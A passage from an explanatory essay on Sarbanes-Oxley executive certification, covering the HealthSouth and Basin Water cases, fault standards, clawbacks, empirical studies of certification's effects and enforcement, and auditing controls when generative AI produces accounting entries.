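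Mark Zauderer, a New York lawyer, told the Los Angeles Times that "the 'I didn't know' defense is still alive and well." Earlier that year another jury had rejected the same defence from Bernard Ebbers of WorldCom. A chief executive who claims ignorance is relying on the jury to believe it.

### The civil judgments

In January 2006 a state judge in Alabama ordered Scrushy to return more than $47.8 million in bonuses he had received from 1997 to 2002, according to JURIST's *Former HealthSouth CEO ordered to repay $48 million in shareholder lawsuit* (2006). A shareholder had argued that the bonuses unjustly enriched Scrushy because HealthSouth had not met the performance standards required for them. That argument does not depend on whether he knew about the fraud.

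A larger shareholder case came to trial in 2009. By then Scrushy was in prison for unrelated bribery, and he testified in leg shackles. He portrayed himself as a victim who had known nothing until the FBI's raid in 2003, and he blamed the five finance chiefs, according to Courthouse News' *Scrushy Testifies at Civil Trial*.

Judge Allwin Horn, who heard the case without a jury, did not believe Scrushy. Horn found that Scrushy "knew of and participated in" the false reports, according to Claims Journal (2009). He set damages at $3.115 billion. A $239 million credit for judgments against other defendants reduced this to $2.876 billion, as The D&O Diary's *The $3 Billion Man and Other Web Notes* (2009) explains.

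The jury and the judge applied different standards of proof. Criminal jurors must be sure beyond a reasonable doubt, while a judge in most civil cases need only find the claim more likely true than not. Someone who thought it 80% likely that Scrushy knew the accounts were false should have acquitted him in 2005 and ruled against him in 2009.

### Basin Water's six sales

Peter Jensen founded Basin Water in 1999 to make equipment that cleaned drinking water for towns. Thomas Tekulve joined as finance chief in 2004, and the company went public in May 2006. The SEC later alleged that Basin had overstated its revenue by 13% in 2006 and 74% in 2007 (SEC, *In the Matter of Thomas C. Tekulve, Jr., CPA*, 2017).

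HealthSouth's staff had entered made-up numbers. The dispute at Basin was over whether the company could yet treat six deals, all with real contracts, as sales. One customer, Thermax, offered to buy two water-softening units, but only if Venezuela's state oil company ordered them from Thermax by the end of November 2006. Thermax's representative testified that Jensen accepted this condition by phone, but Jensen testified that he had rejected it. Thermax then sent a purchase order for $860,320 that left out the condition but referred vaguely to the terms of the Venezuelan order, and Basin recorded $642,000 of revenue over the next four quarters. Whether the certified accounts were right about this deal depended largely on what was said in that phone call.

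The SEC alleged that in other deals, Basin in effect supplied the money that specially created companies used to buy its equipment, and had no reasonable expectation of getting that money back.

Basin issued corrected accounts in February 2009, after both men had left, and filed for bankruptcy that July. The SEC sued the two men in 2011. The trial judge, who heard the case without a jury, decided that Basin had recorded its revenue properly. He had already rejected the claim that the officers had certified false reports. In his view, Rule 13a-14, the SEC rule that implements the Section 302 certificate, allowed the SEC to sue officers who failed to sign but not officers who signed something false, so the SEC would have had to pursue false certificates under its other powers.

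### "A sufficient basis to believe"

The Ninth Circuit reversed both decisions in *U.S. Securities & Exchange Commission v. Jensen* (2016). The SEC had been entitled to a jury, so the trial judge's findings about the six deals no longer stood. The court also held that the duty to sign the certificate includes a duty to be truthful. It used a dictionary definition of "certify" and concluded that "one cannot certify a fact about which one is ignorant".

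Read literally, that would prevent any chief executive from certifying a large company's accounts, and any official from certifying a list of targets that an AI system had chosen from more data than anyone could check. The holding itself requires only that an officer have "a sufficient basis to believe that the certification is accurate." Good evidence is enough, even if the officer has not seen the facts firsthand.

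The holding makes it much riskier for an officer to ask no questions and rely on the knowledge qualifier in clause 2. An officer needs some reason to believe the report, and not having heard of any problems is a weak reason if nobody has looked for them.

The court did not explain how much evidence is sufficient, because it only had to decide whether the SEC could bring the claim. A lawyer advising Ardley could not tell from the opinion whether 30 sub-certifications would be enough, or whether the chief executive should also have seen the test results. The decision also binds only the federal courts in the Ninth Circuit.

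### How careless is too careless

Suppose Ardley's warehouse manager has again invented $40 million of stock and the chief executive has certified the accounts. The legal consequences depend on the chief executive's state of mind.

Section 906 punishes only officers who knowingly certify a false report. The law journal article *Executive Certification Requirements in the Sarbanes-oxley Act of 2002* argued for extending the crime to reckless officers because this would probably make company reports more accurate. Congress has not made this change.

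Wilful blindness is the nearest thing to an exception, because courts generally treat people who deliberately avoid learning a fact as if they knew it. The Supreme Court set out the test in Global-Tech v. SEB, a 2011 patent case that borrowed the idea from criminal law. The person must believe it highly probable that the fact exists and must take deliberate steps to avoid confirming it. Ardley's chief executive would meet the test by ordering staff to withhold the recount after hearing that the stock was probably fake. Merely failing to ask for the recount would not be enough.

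A step below is recklessness, which the Ninth Circuit defines in securities fraud cases as an extreme departure from ordinary care that creates a danger of misleading investors. The person must have known of the danger, or it must have been so obvious that they must have been aware of it. Negligence is a failure to take the care a reasonable officer would, and it does not require awareness of the danger.

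The three Ninth Circuit judges agreed that an officer can break Rule 13a-14 by signing a false certificate, but disagreed on whether to decide how much fault this requires. The majority left the question open because neither side had argued it, though it noted that another appeals court had read a related rule, on falsifying a company's books, as requiring no intent to deceive.

Judge Carlos Bea would have settled the matter by requiring at least recklessness. He argued that "false" ordinarily means intentionally untrue, and that a certificate can be inaccurate without being false. He also relied on the SEC's own 2002 release, which listed the laws under which an officer might be liable for a false certification. He read each of those laws as requiring knowledge or recklessness.

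Neither argument is conclusive. People often call a statement false without implying that anyone lied, and the part of the rule that the court quoted doesn't contain the word "false". Bea's second argument depended on courts deferring to an agency's reading of its own rules, and the Supreme Court narrowed that deference in Kisor v. Wilkie in 2019. Bea was also inconsistent about his own standard. At one point he described recklessness as "inexcusable negligence", although the definition he had just quoted says that even inexcusable negligence is not enough.

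In *Unflexed Muscle* (2025), their summary on the CLS Blue Sky Blog, law professor Marc Steinberg and A.B. Steinberg disagree with Bea and read the rule as covering negligent officers as well as dishonest ones. Their reading fits the majority's wording better than Bea's does, since ordinary carelessness can easily leave an officer without a sufficient basis for signing. But the majority expressly declined to go that far. *Unflexed Muscle* also faults the SEC for rarely enforcing the rule. The SEC has never brought a case for negligent certification alone, and its leadership since January 2025 has moved away from negligence-based charges and towards intentional misconduct, according to *SEC Enforcement in Financial Reporting and Disclosure*, a review of fiscal 2025.

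Applied to Ardley, the positions come out like this:

| What the chief executive did | State of mind | Crime under Section 906? | Breach of Rule 13a-14? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read an email proving that the stock was invented, and signed | Knowledge | Yes | Yes |
| Strongly suspected it and told staff not to send the recount | Wilful blindness | Probably | Yes |
| Ignored an obvious warning and signed the report unread | Recklessness | No | Yes, even on Bea's reading |
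| Read the report, but never asked who had counted the stock, as a careful officer would have | Negligence | No | Yes for Steinberg and Steinberg, no for Bea, undecided in the Ninth Circuit |
| Asked, saw good test results and was deceived | No fault | No | Probably not |

### The unread certificate

The third row is close to the case in the SEC's 2004 complaint against Kushner, the chief executive who allegedly signed a filing and its certificate without reading either. His company filed its annual report on May 20 with badly misstated accounts and forged auditors' reports. According to the complaint, which Posner quotes, the auditors had told Kushner and other executives about these misstatements earlier that day. Kushner signed anyway, relying only on a director's word that the documents were accurate.

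The SEC alleged that Kushner "knew, or was reckless in not knowing," that the accounts were false. But it described his duty less strictly, as a duty to review the filing and take reasonable steps to check it. An officer who fails to take reasonable steps is merely negligent. The SEC could mix the two standards because Kushner's alleged conduct would have failed either one. Posner, a securities lawyer, noted that the SEC could bring the same charge in far less egregious cases.

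The complaint contains only allegations, so it can't settle what the law requires, but it suggests that the SEC considered a single colleague's assurance an inadequate basis for signing. Ardley's chief executive would be in a stronger position with 30 specific sub-certifications, provided he or she had read them and had no warning that they were wrong.

### Pay that an innocent officer must return

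Section 304, the clawback provision, does not distinguish between these grades of fault. The trial judge in the Basin Water case had ruled that officers need not return their pay unless they had committed misconduct themselves. The Ninth Circuit disagreed. The statute refers to the company's failure to comply with the reporting rules "as a result of misconduct", and the court read this as the company's misconduct. It also noted that Congress had enacted broader wording than an earlier House proposal, which would have taken pay only from officers and directors who had themselves engaged in misconduct.

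The court treated repayment as recovery of money the officer should never have had, rather than as punishment. It quoted a 2010 decision in a case against a chief executive named Jenkins, in which the SEC blamed the finance chief, the chief operating officer and other employees for hiding losses. The judge in that case reasoned that a chief executive can benefit unfairly from misconduct without knowing about it.

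Suppose Ardley's chief executive received a $2 million bonus and made a $1 million profit selling Ardley shares in the 12 months after the false accounts were published. If the warehouse manager's fraud forces Ardley to restate its accounts, the SEC can seek to have all $3 million repaid to the company, even if the chief executive prepared carefully before signing. The chief executive would keep a fixed salary and any bonus received after those 12 months.

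An honest accounting mistake should not trigger repayment, because the statute requires misconduct by someone. The majority did not define misconduct. Bea would have required an intentional violation of a law or standard by an employee acting within the scope of their job. As an example of a case without misconduct, he cited a Texas judge's decision about Life Partners, whose staff had relied in good faith on the outside auditor. The following year another appeals court overturned that judge's refusal to order repayment (U.S. District Court for the Western District of Texas, 2018). Relying on an auditor may therefore protect an officer's pay less than Bea supposed.

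Both men settled the Basin Water case in September 2017, before it reached a jury, without admitting or denying the SEC's allegations. Jensen agreed to repay $1,551,077 under Section 304, pay a $130,000 penalty and stay out of the leadership of public companies for three years, according to the U.S. District Court for the Central District of California's *Final Judgment as to Defendant Peter L. Jensen* (2017). The repayment was about a sixth of the $9 million profit that the SEC had accused him of making on Basin shares. Tekulve accepted the same penalty and a one-year ban but had to repay only $1,200, according to the U.S. District Court for the Central District of California's *Securities and Exchange Commission v. Peter L Jensen et al* (2017). The SEC also suspended Tekulve from practising before it as an accountant, though he could apply for reinstatement after a year.

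Because the case settled, no court decided whether either man had a sufficient basis for his certificates, or whether he was innocent, careless or dishonest. The rule about pay did not depend on the answer. Under the Ninth Circuit's reading of Section 304, executives would lose their bonuses even if they could prove that their subordinates had deceived them. Scrushy also lost his bonuses, although his claim that his subordinates had deceived him had been enough for a criminal jury to acquit him.

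## Whether certification changed behaviour or was enforced

Court cases like HealthSouth's involve only certifications alleged to be false. To find out whether signing makes a difference at ordinary companies, researchers needed many executives to sign at known times. The SEC incidentally created those conditions in the summer of 2002.

On June 27, about a month before Congress passed Sarbanes-Oxley, the SEC ordered the chief executives and chief financial officers of 947 companies to swear that their recent annual and quarterly reports were accurate, or to explain under oath why they could not. The order covered listed companies with 2001 revenue above $1.2 billion, and about 690 of them had to respond by August 14. Griffin (2003) counted 631 that met the deadline and 64 that did not, many of which had extensions. Dynegy and Adelphia were among those that could not certify, according to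 CNN/Money's *SEC certification* (2002). HealthSouth's officers certified false accounts on August 14.

The SEC listed the sworn statements on its website as they arrived, so researchers know when investors could learn that a company's officers had signed. If investors learned anything new from the signatures, the share price should have moved at about that time.

### Measuring the reaction

A share price moves every day for reasons unrelated to the company, so researchers look at the abnormal return, which is the actual return minus the return that the market's movement predicts:

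abnormal return = actual return − (*a* + *b* × market return)

They estimate *a* and *b* from the share's past behaviour. Suppose that for Ardley *a* is zero and *b* is 1.2, so its shares usually rise 1.2% when the market rises 1%. If the market rises 1% on the day Ardley's officers certify, and its shares rise 2%, the abnormal return is 0.8%, or 80 basis points (hundredths of a percentage point). Ardley might also have won a large order that day, so one company's figure is weak evidence. Averaging over hundreds of companies removes most of the effect of such unrelated news.

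*Is CEO Certification of Earnings Numbers Value-Relevant?*, by Bhattacharya, Groznik and Haslem, studied the 688 companies it counted as facing the August deadline. It found no significant abnormal return for either the companies that certified or those that failed to. Haslem's explanation was that investors had already worked out which companies had reliable accounts. He said of certification, "It imposes cost, but there's not a lot of benefit" (Yeager 2007, in *FSU researcher*).

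The share prices do not establish the second half of that remark. Suppose investors are 98% sure that a company will certify, and that failing to would cost it 20% of its value. Its price already includes nearly all the benefit of certifying, so the signature should add only about 0.4%. If they are 99.9% sure, it should add about 0.02%, which no study could detect. The companies that failed to certify were bankrupt or had well-known accounting problems, so investors had little reason to doubt the others. The result shows that investors learned little from the signatures, but it does not show whether executives had checked their accounts more carefully before signing.

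Griffin and a co-author, David Lont, thought the effect might appear in the size of price movements rather than their direction. If half the companies' share prices rise by 2% and half fall by 2%, the average abnormal return is zero even though investors have reacted. Griffin and Lont therefore measured the size of price movements regardless of direction. For 645 companies, they compared movements in the summer of 2002 with movements around the same companies' filings in earlier years. Prices moved more than usual around June 27, when the SEC issued its order, around July 25, when Congress passed the Act, and around August 2, when the SEC proposed extending certification to all companies. They also moved more than usual for companies that certified on August 14, but not for those that certified on other days.

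Griffin told the SEC that investors seemed uncertain about what certification would cost. He and Lont also criticised the earlier study by Bhattacharya and colleagues for comparing each day's movement with an average that included the certification days, which makes an unusual day look more normal. The study had also not allowed for companies that announced earnings at about the same time.

Other news could also have affected returns on their own dates. WorldCom had admitted its misstatements on June 25, and the Act that Congress passed on July 25 did much more than require certificates. Subtracting the market's return removes the average effect of such news, but some companies would have suffered more from it than others, and the difference would look like a reaction to certification.

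*CEOs'/CFOs' Swearing by the Numbers* (Chang, Chen and colleagues, 2006) found a more favourable result from the same order. Companies that certified by the deadline had positive abnormal returns on average, and returns were higher for those that were under investigation, had used Andersen as their auditor or had been aggressive in recording revenue. The gap between dealers' buying and selling prices for the shares also narrowed, which suggests that investors worried less afterwards about trading with someone better informed.

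This is hard to reconcile with the view that certification was a non-event. The average effect was probably so small that whether researchers find it depends on their method. But the pattern in the returns makes sense, because a signature should matter more at a company whose accounts investors had reason to distrust.

### Why banks may have been different

The most detailed evidence of a positive reaction comes from *Stock Market Reaction to Financial Statement Certification by Bank Holding Company CEOs* (Hirtle 2003, revised 2005), a Federal Reserve Bank of New York study. The order covered 44 bank holding companies (companies that own banks), and all certified. Hirtle dropped four that were mainly in other businesses, such as the insurer MetLife. The main test also left out three with other important news on the relevant days, leaving 37.

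On the day a bank certified, its shares rose an average of 20 to 30 basis points more than expected, too little to rule out chance. The ten banks in the test that certified by August 9 gained 80 to 100 basis points, which was statistically significant, while later certifiers showed no consistent gain. North Fork and Hibernia, the first two to certify, did so on July 31 and gained 220 to 245 basis points.

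Other banks' shares also rose on July 31, by an average of 45 to 75 basis points, although those banks had not yet certified. Hirtle interprets this to mean that the first two signatures persuaded investors that the rest would follow. If so, the gain on the day a later bank certified reflects only part of the effect. Adding the gains from both days gives a total of 85 to 100 basis points, or roughly $85 million to $100 million for a bank worth $10 billion.

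Much of this depends on a single day, July 31, the day after President Bush signed Sarbanes-Oxley. Hirtle's best defence is a comparison with the 25 next-largest banks, which were too small for the SEC's order but would have to comply with the Act. Their shares did not rise, as they should have if investors had been reacting to the Act or to good news about banking in general.

Banks reacted even though they already file quarterly accounts with the Federal Reserve, whose examiners check some of the figures. One possible reason is that outsiders find it hard to judge what a bank owns. A loan to a small private manufacturer has no price that anyone can look up, as a retailer's coats do. It is worth only what the manufacturer will repay, and the bank knows far more about that than its shareholders do. A bank can also swap its securities for riskier ones within days, so that its last quarterly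 report no longer describes it well.

Hirtle tested this by comparing banks. Gains were larger at banks with more loans and securities available for sale, more non-performing loans, and more lending to businesses and commercial property. They were also about 70 basis points larger for each step by which the two main credit-rating agencies disagreed about a bank's debt. Two other signs of opacity, including how widely analysts' profit forecasts differed, had no clear relationship with the gains. Since there were only 37 banks, the overall pattern is more reliable than any one of these figures.

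There was also some evidence of a longer effect. Over the five quarters from late 2002, analysts' forecasts converged more for the banks under the order than for the 25 smaller banks. But by then the smaller banks' officers were also signing certificates, so certification alone can't easily explain the difference.

A rise in the share price means that investors found the signature reassuring. They could have been wrong, as HealthSouth's investors were.

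### What people close to the process thought

Executives may have begun asking better questions before they signed, which share prices would not reveal. Several researchers asked people who worked with them.

*Corporate Governance in the Post-Sarbanes-Oxley Era* (Cohen, Krishnamoorthy and Wright, 2010) draws on interviews with 30 audit managers and partners from three of the four largest accounting firms. According to CFO magazine, they said audit committees had more influence than before over hiring and firing the auditor, but still less than management. Many committees were also reluctant to settle disputes between management and auditors, although the Act had given them that job.

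Cohen, Hayes and colleagues interviewed 22 experienced directors for *The effectiveness of SOX regulation*. The directors thought the Act's requirements for financial expertise and internal controls had improved the audit committee's monitoring. But they may have been judging their own work, and 22 people are too few to represent thousands of boards.

The largest of these surveys covered the certificate itself. For *The Perceived Effectiveness of the Officer Certification Requirement under Sarbanes-Oxley* (2011), Engebretson and Meier posted questionnaires to 1,600 people in five professions and received 308 usable replies, a response rate of about 21%. The table gives average answers on a scale from 1 (strongly agree) to 5 (strongly disagree).

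| Statement about certification | Internal auditors (88) | Accounting educators (62) | Financial analysts (47) | Public accountants (60) | Bankers (51) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| It makes companies better at identifying risks and more aware of controls | 2.27 | 2.37 | 2.53 | 2.91 | 2.96 |
| It ensures that reports contain no material untruth or omission | 3.51 | 3.90 | 3.55 | 3.95 | 3.70 |
| The two officers cannot know what is happening in all their operations | 2.84 | 2.56 | 2.48 | 2.50 | 2.31 |
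| Its costs outweigh its benefits | 3.44 | 3.50 | 3.04 | 3.31 | 2.34 |
| It will lead officers to find ways of shielding their personal assets | 2.20 | 2.43 | 1.89 | 2.25 | 1.86 |

All five groups tended to agree that certification makes companies more aware of their controls, though public accountants and bankers agreed only slightly. None thought it guarantees accurate reports. The groups also tended to agree that officers cannot know everything they are signing for.

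The internal auditors were the most positive about controls. Engebretson and Meier suggest the Act gave these auditors the power to insist on procedures they had been recommending for decades. They were therefore well placed to notice an improvement, but also had a reason to like the law. The bankers, who depend on other companies' accounts when they lend, were the least impressed.

The survey included no chief executives, and it measured opinions rather than what anyone did before signing. Engebretson and Meier acknowledge that counting false accounts before and after the requirement began would be a better test, but such a count is difficult because companies don't disclose that their accounts are false.

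*Do CEO/CFO Certifications Provide a Signal of Credible Financial Reporting?* (2014) studied companies that could choose whether to certify, and found that those that did were less likely to adjust their accounts in ways that raised reported profit. Signing may have made their officers more careful. But it seems at least as likely that officers with honest accounts were more willing to sign, in which case making everyone sign would not produce the same difference.

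### Weaknesses reported too late

Researchers cannot see hidden false accounts, but they can study companies that later correct theirs. A company that restates its accounts often also admits that its controls were weak. Researchers can then check what its managers reported about those controls in the years when the accounts were wrong.

*How Effective Is Internal Control Reporting under SOX 404?* (Rice and Weber, 2012) found that only 32.4% of companies whose misstatements resulted from weak controls had reported a material weakness during the period of the misstatement, and that this share fell over time. The others had reported that their controls were effective, and their auditors had agreed.

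Some of these managers had presumably looked and missed the weakness, and others may have found it and kept quiet. Rice and Weber could not tell which managers had done which, but they could check which companies were more likely to report. Larger companies, companies that needed to raise money and companies that paid their auditor more for non-audit services were less likely to report. Companies with a new auditor or new managers were more likely to, perhaps because newcomers could blame their predecessors. Skill at detecting weaknesses is unlikely to explain, by itself, why companies that needed investors' money reported less often.

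The sample contains only companies that restated. Some companies with weak controls never publish a material error, and some report a weakness and fix it before it causes one. The 32.4% therefore doesn't measure how often companies in general report their weaknesses.

These reports come under Section 404, but they also bear on the Section 302 certificates, because in clause 4 the same two officers state that they have evaluated the controls. So at about two-thirds of the companies, the officers either evaluated the controls and missed a material weakness, or found one and did not report it.

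### The advantage of not knowing

*Does SOX 404 Have Teeth?* (Rice, Weber and Wu, 2015), a follow-up study, examined whether anyone was penalised for this. It covered 659 companies that restated their accounts between November 2004 and the end of 2010. Of these, 134 had reported a material weakness in their controls beforehand and 525 had not. After restating, 314 of the 525 acknowledged that their controls had been weak, according to the American Accounting Association's *Now further reason for doubt about SOX 404*. Of the 448 companies that admitted a weakness at some point, 30% had done so in time to warn investors, close to the figure in the earlier study.

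The researchers compared what happened to the two groups, allowing for the size and length of the misstatement and for how far the share price had fallen. They found no evidence that companies that had stayed silent were more likely to suffer for it. The companies that had warned investors generally fared worse:

| Consequence | How much more likely at companies that had reported a weakness |
|---|---|
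| SEC enforcement action | About 6% |
| Class action by shareholders | 5 to 10% |
| New chief executive or finance chief within a year | 15 to 26% |
| New auditor | 6 to 9% |

The pattern was the same among companies where there was evidence of deliberate misreporting.

Rice and colleagues think the explanation is what investigators have to prove. An executive who reported nothing can more easily claim to have been surprised by an error in the stock than one who had already reported that the stock records were unreliable. Weber likewise said the SEC has an easier case against managers who admitted early on that something was wrong, according to UConn School of Business' *Does SOX 404 Have Teeth?* (2015).

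Global Compliance News warned companies not to treat the study as a guide to disclosure, because the SEC would quite likely act against people who deliberately withheld a weakness they knew about. But this warning makes ignorance more attractive. Suppose Ardley's finance chief is deciding whether to order an extra test of the stock records in one warehouse. If the test finds a material weakness, the finance chief must either report it and face a greater risk of dismissal if the accounts later prove wrong, or conceal it and risk a fraud case. Without the test, there is nothing to report or conceal. The certificate was supposed to remove the Enron defence of ignorance, but it seems to have left much of that defence in place for weaknesses in controls.

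An important objection to this argument is that an officer who finds a weakness can repair it, and may then never have to restate. In a hypothetical example, 100 companies look for weaknesses, report them and begin repairs, while another 100 with equally weak controls don't look. Five of the first group later restate, and two of their chief executives lose their jobs. In the second group, 20 restate and five chief executives lose their jobs. Among companies that restate, chief executives whose companies had reported a weakness are more likely to lose their jobs (40% against 25%). But across all the companies, chief executives who didn't look are two and a half times as likely to lose their jobs (5% against 2%).

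These numbers are invented, and a sample of only restating companies can't show whether the real ones are similar. Rice and colleagues' evidence therefore doesn't prove that officers are better off overall not knowing about weak controls. It does suggest that telling investors weak controls were effective brought no added penalty, which gives an officer less reason to look for weaknesses.

### Keeping the job after a restatement

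Boards may also penalise their own officers. Pozner, Mohliver and Moore (2022) argue in *The Certification Effect of New Legislation* that the Act protected some chief executives from dismissal. They reason that a company subject to strict rules can point to its compliance as evidence that it is well run, while an exempt company has no such evidence and may replace its chief executive after a scandal to show that it takes the problem seriously.

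One study tested whether the Act changed how often companies replaced their chief executive after restating their accounts. It used the exemption from Section 404 for companies with a public float below $75 million, since companies just above and just below that line should be much alike apart from the exemption. The main sample had 84 companies that restated between 1997 and mid-2006, all with a float of no more than $150 million. In the study's statistical model, after the Act passed, fully covered companies became 26% less likely to replace the chief executive following a restatement, while exempt companies became 45% more likely to do so.

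The counts behind these percentages are small:

| Companies | Replaced the chief executive, before the Act | Replaced the chief executive, after the Act |
|---|---|---|
| Exempt from Section 404 | 1 of 6 (17%) | 8 of 17 (47%) |
| Fully covered | 6 of 27 (22%) | 8 of 34 (24%) |

In the raw figures, chief executives of fully covered companies were no less likely to depart after the Act than before it. A lower risk appears only after the model adjusts for differences such as company size and media attention. The increase at exempt companies is large, but the pre-Act figure is based on only six companies. If the Act had made no difference and the nine departures at exempt companies had been spread at random, those six would have had at most one about 21% of the time.

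The researchers also counted every restatement after July 30, 2002, as coming after the Act, but Section 404 took effect only in November 2004. For more than half of that period, the "fully covered" companies were not yet filing the reports that supposedly protected them. Pozner and colleagues argue that the law's passage was enough to make these companies look respectable. That is possible, but investors would have had to give companies credit for rules that did not yet apply.

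The researchers found no similar effect for finance chiefs, who are more directly responsible for the accounts. They take this as a sign that replacing the chief executive was partly a gesture. Their own work on a wider set of companies found that the Act made boards more likely to replace the chief executive after a restatement. The protection, if it exists, may be limited to small companies near the threshold. Officers on both sides of the threshold had to sign certificates, so the study tests the effect of stricter control rules and can't show what the signature did.

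### How rarely the SEC uses the rule

From 2020 to 2024 the SEC brought fewer than two dozen actions accusing chief executives or chief financial officers of breaking Rule 13a-14, its rule on the Section 302 certificate, according to Steinberg and Steinberg's summary on the CLS Blue Sky Blog. It filed 784 enforcement actions of all kinds in fiscal 2023 and 583 in fiscal 2024.

The few actions the SEC did bring mostly involved small companies. Steinberg and Steinberg write that enforcement against the heads of companies in the S&P 500, an index of large American companies, is "nearly nonexistent". This may be partly because an executive's involvement is easier to prove at a small company. The chief executive there often negotiates the disputed sale personally, as the SEC alleged at Basin Water, and investigators can find the emails. At a company with 200,000 employees, the person who made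 the false entry may be eight levels below the person who signed the certification.

False certification was also seldom the main charge, and the SEC usually added it to a fraud case. The SEC has apparently brought only one case for knowingly false certification alone, and it has never brought one for negligent certification alone. Some officers have settled claims that they certified negligently, but when an officer refuses to settle, the SEC adds a fraud charge.

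Steinberg and Steinberg consider this a failure to carry out Congress's intent. The SEC could reply that it has limited staff and that a fraud charge carries heavier consequences. If it can prove that a chief executive lied to investors, adding a charge about the certificate changes little, much as it did in the prosecution of Scrushy. But this reply doesn't cover officers who were merely careless, because a fraud charge requires at least recklessness. The certificate rule, which the SEC has hardly used, may be the best way to reach them.

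### Whether a rare penalty can deter

Two dozen cases in five years could mean that the rule works. If the possibility of 20 years in prison under Section 906 stops most officers from signing accounts they know to be false, the authorities will have few to pursue. For a chief executive who earns $10 million a year, even a 1% chance of prison might outweigh the benefit of reporting a better quarter. The count also leaves out officers whom the Justice Department prosecuted and those whom the SEC sued for fraud without mentioning the certificate.

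*How Sarbanes-Oxley Changed Firms' Responses to Announcements of Earnings Restatements* (Pozner, 2021) reports that restatements had once seemed an obscure technical matter. After the scandals and the Act, journalists and the public understood them better, and press coverage had more influence on whether a company dismissed its chief executive. On this account, the law worked largely by changing what people expected of executives. That doesn't require the SEC to sue anyone, so the number of cases is an incomplete measure of the law's effect.

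Both arguments are plausible for officers who know that the accounts are false. The certificate frightened Weston Smith at HealthSouth enough that he tried to leave the company, but he then signed it. Nobody can count the finance chiefs elsewhere who refused to sign something similar, and any fraud that ended before it reached the accounts would not appear in the enforcement figures.

The theory that penalties are rare because officers obey is much harder to believe for statements about controls. Rice and colleagues identified 314 companies that had not reported a weakness in time and later admitted to having one. They found no sign that the companies, their managers or their auditors were more likely to face consequences for the late disclosure. Some of the officers had probably made an honest effort, but with the admissions on file, these companies were the obvious place for regulators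 to look for careless evaluations.

An officer who skips a test has much less to fear than one who invents revenue. The first is negligent at worst, and the SEC has never sued anyone for that alone. The system is therefore weakest in the clause meant to make executives find things out. Executives may also have become less afraid over time. According to the American Accounting Association, Weber noted that companies reported fewer weaknesses as the years passed and the pictures of executives in handcuffs grew old. Better controls could explain that decline, but a smaller share of the companies that had weaknesses also reported them. Better controls don't explain that as easily, unless companies fixed the obvious weaknesses first and the remaining ones were hard to find.

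## Certifying accounts that AI helped to produce

When Congress passed Sarbanes-Oxley, executives were already answering for figures that no person had calculated. Companies began moving their ledgers onto computers in the 1950s. At first, many auditors checked the results without examining the programs. They worked out the correct total for a batch of invoices by hand and compared it with the printout. This became harder as companies stopped printing the intermediate steps, and auditors had to start examining the programs and checking who could change them.

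Spreadsheets were harder to control, because any accountant could write one. Panko and Ordway (2008), in *Sarbanes-Oxley*, reviewed the evidence on how companies used them. In 2005, Panko polled about 800 finance professionals, and 88% said their firm used spreadsheets of material importance in its financial reporting. Audits of working spreadsheets had found errors in 94% of them, and the studies that counted formulas had found errors in 5.2% of the formulas. At that rate, if errors are independent, a figure that depends on 20 formulas has about a 66% chance of relying on at least one that is wrong.

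It is unclear how many of these errors would have mattered to investors. Two professional spreadsheet auditors gave Panko figures suggesting that about 5% of spreadsheets had disastrous errors. But the accounting firm Coopers & Lybrand had found that 91% of the spreadsheets it checked had errors that changed a bottom-line figure by at least 5%. Few companies tested their spreadsheets cell by cell, and many that reported testing had probably just looked them over. Their officers still signed the certifications, and could truthfully say that they knew of no errors.

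A correct formula can also use false data. John Rusnak, a currency trader at the US bank Allfirst, hid $691 million in losses, partly by persuading back-office staff to calculate the risk of his trades from data on his own computer.

### Why one test of a fixed program can last for years

Suppose Ardley's payment software blocks any invoice that exceeds the purchase order by more than 1%. A tester submits one invoice that is 3% above the purchase order and another that matches it, and checks that the software blocks the first and pays the second. Repeating this 25 times, as the tester did with the warehouse recounts, would add little because the program will do the same thing each time.

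The PCAOB's AS 2201 therefore allows an auditor who has tested a fully automated control once to treat the result as a baseline and rely on it in later years without repeating the test. The standard calls this benchmarking and sets two main conditions. The company's general controls over program changes, access and computer operations must be effective, and the auditor must keep testing them. The auditor must also verify that the automated control has not changed since the baseline.

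Benchmarking works best when the auditor can match the control to a defined program, the software rarely changes, and there is a reliable record of when each program was compiled. According to the standard, it is especially effective for purchased software whose vendor doesn't let customers modify the code. The auditor also has to consider the data the program uses, since a correct interest calculation gives wrong results if someone alters the table of rates.

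A baseline eventually expires. The standard sets no fixed period, but the consultancy Protiviti (2022) describes three years as generally appropriate. A change in the business can make a baseline expire sooner. For example, a control written for a file of positive amounts stops working when the file starts to include credits.

### Which conditions fail for a generative model

Now suppose Ardley gives the job to a generative AI model, which produces output from patterns it learned from data. The model reads invoices and delivery records and proposes journal entries.

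The model may not treat the same invoice the same way twice. COSO's *Achieving Effective Internal Control Over Generative AI* (2026) therefore recommends treating a model's outputs as claims that need validation. (COSO is a private body sponsored by five accounting and finance associations, and many companies use its framework to assess their controls.) This inconsistency is probably the easiest problem to reduce. Ardley can choose settings that make the output less random and save each output so that nobody has to generate it again.

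The second problem is that the vendor can change the model. Purchased software suited benchmarking because it stayed the same, but many companies use AI models that run on the vendor's computers, and the vendor may update Ardley's model without Ardley doing anything. COSO describes a legal team whose tool for finding contract clauses got worse after a vendor updated the text-recognition software. The team found the problem through its quarterly monitoring and restored the old version within 24 hours. AS 2201 lets auditors use a report by the vendor's own auditor, but they must ask about later changes if a significant period separates that report from the company's year-end. A report that covers the months up to September 30 provides no evidence about a model that the vendor installed in December. Ardley could ask for a contract that keeps the current version in place until its staff have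 tested the new one.

Freezing the model doesn't solve the third problem, which is that a test on one input may reveal little about how the model will handle the next. Someone who reads the 1% rule knows what the payment software will do with an invoice it has never processed, but nobody can read a generative model that way. It might handle 500 deliveries of coats correctly and then misread a contract under which Ardley pays for coats only after selling them, and a frozen model could repeat that mistake every time.

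In another of COSO's cases, a model recorded expenses by following the pattern of past invoices. A supplier switched from monthly to quarterly billing, and the model stopped recording the monthly cost. Accountants caught the omission when they compared the month's figures with what they had expected. The standard's example of the credits is similar, but in that example a programmer could have found the faulty assumption by reading the program.

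Finally, Ardley's accountants can ask the model why it chose an entry, but the reply is more output from the same model and may sound sensible without describing how the model arrived at the entry. In June 2025 Anita Doutt, an SEC accounting official, called the ability to retrace an algorithm's steps a key safeguard, according to Bloomberg Law's *SEC Cautions Companies on Risks AI Poses to Financial Reporting* (2025). Ardley can log the model version, the instructions, the invoice and the result so that an auditor can reconstruct what happened, though not necessarily why the model chose the entry.

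Ardley therefore needs new evidence for each version of the model and, ideally, for each kind of entry, rather than a single test whose result it relies on for three years. The obvious way to get this evidence is to have a person check a sample.

### What 60 correct entries prove

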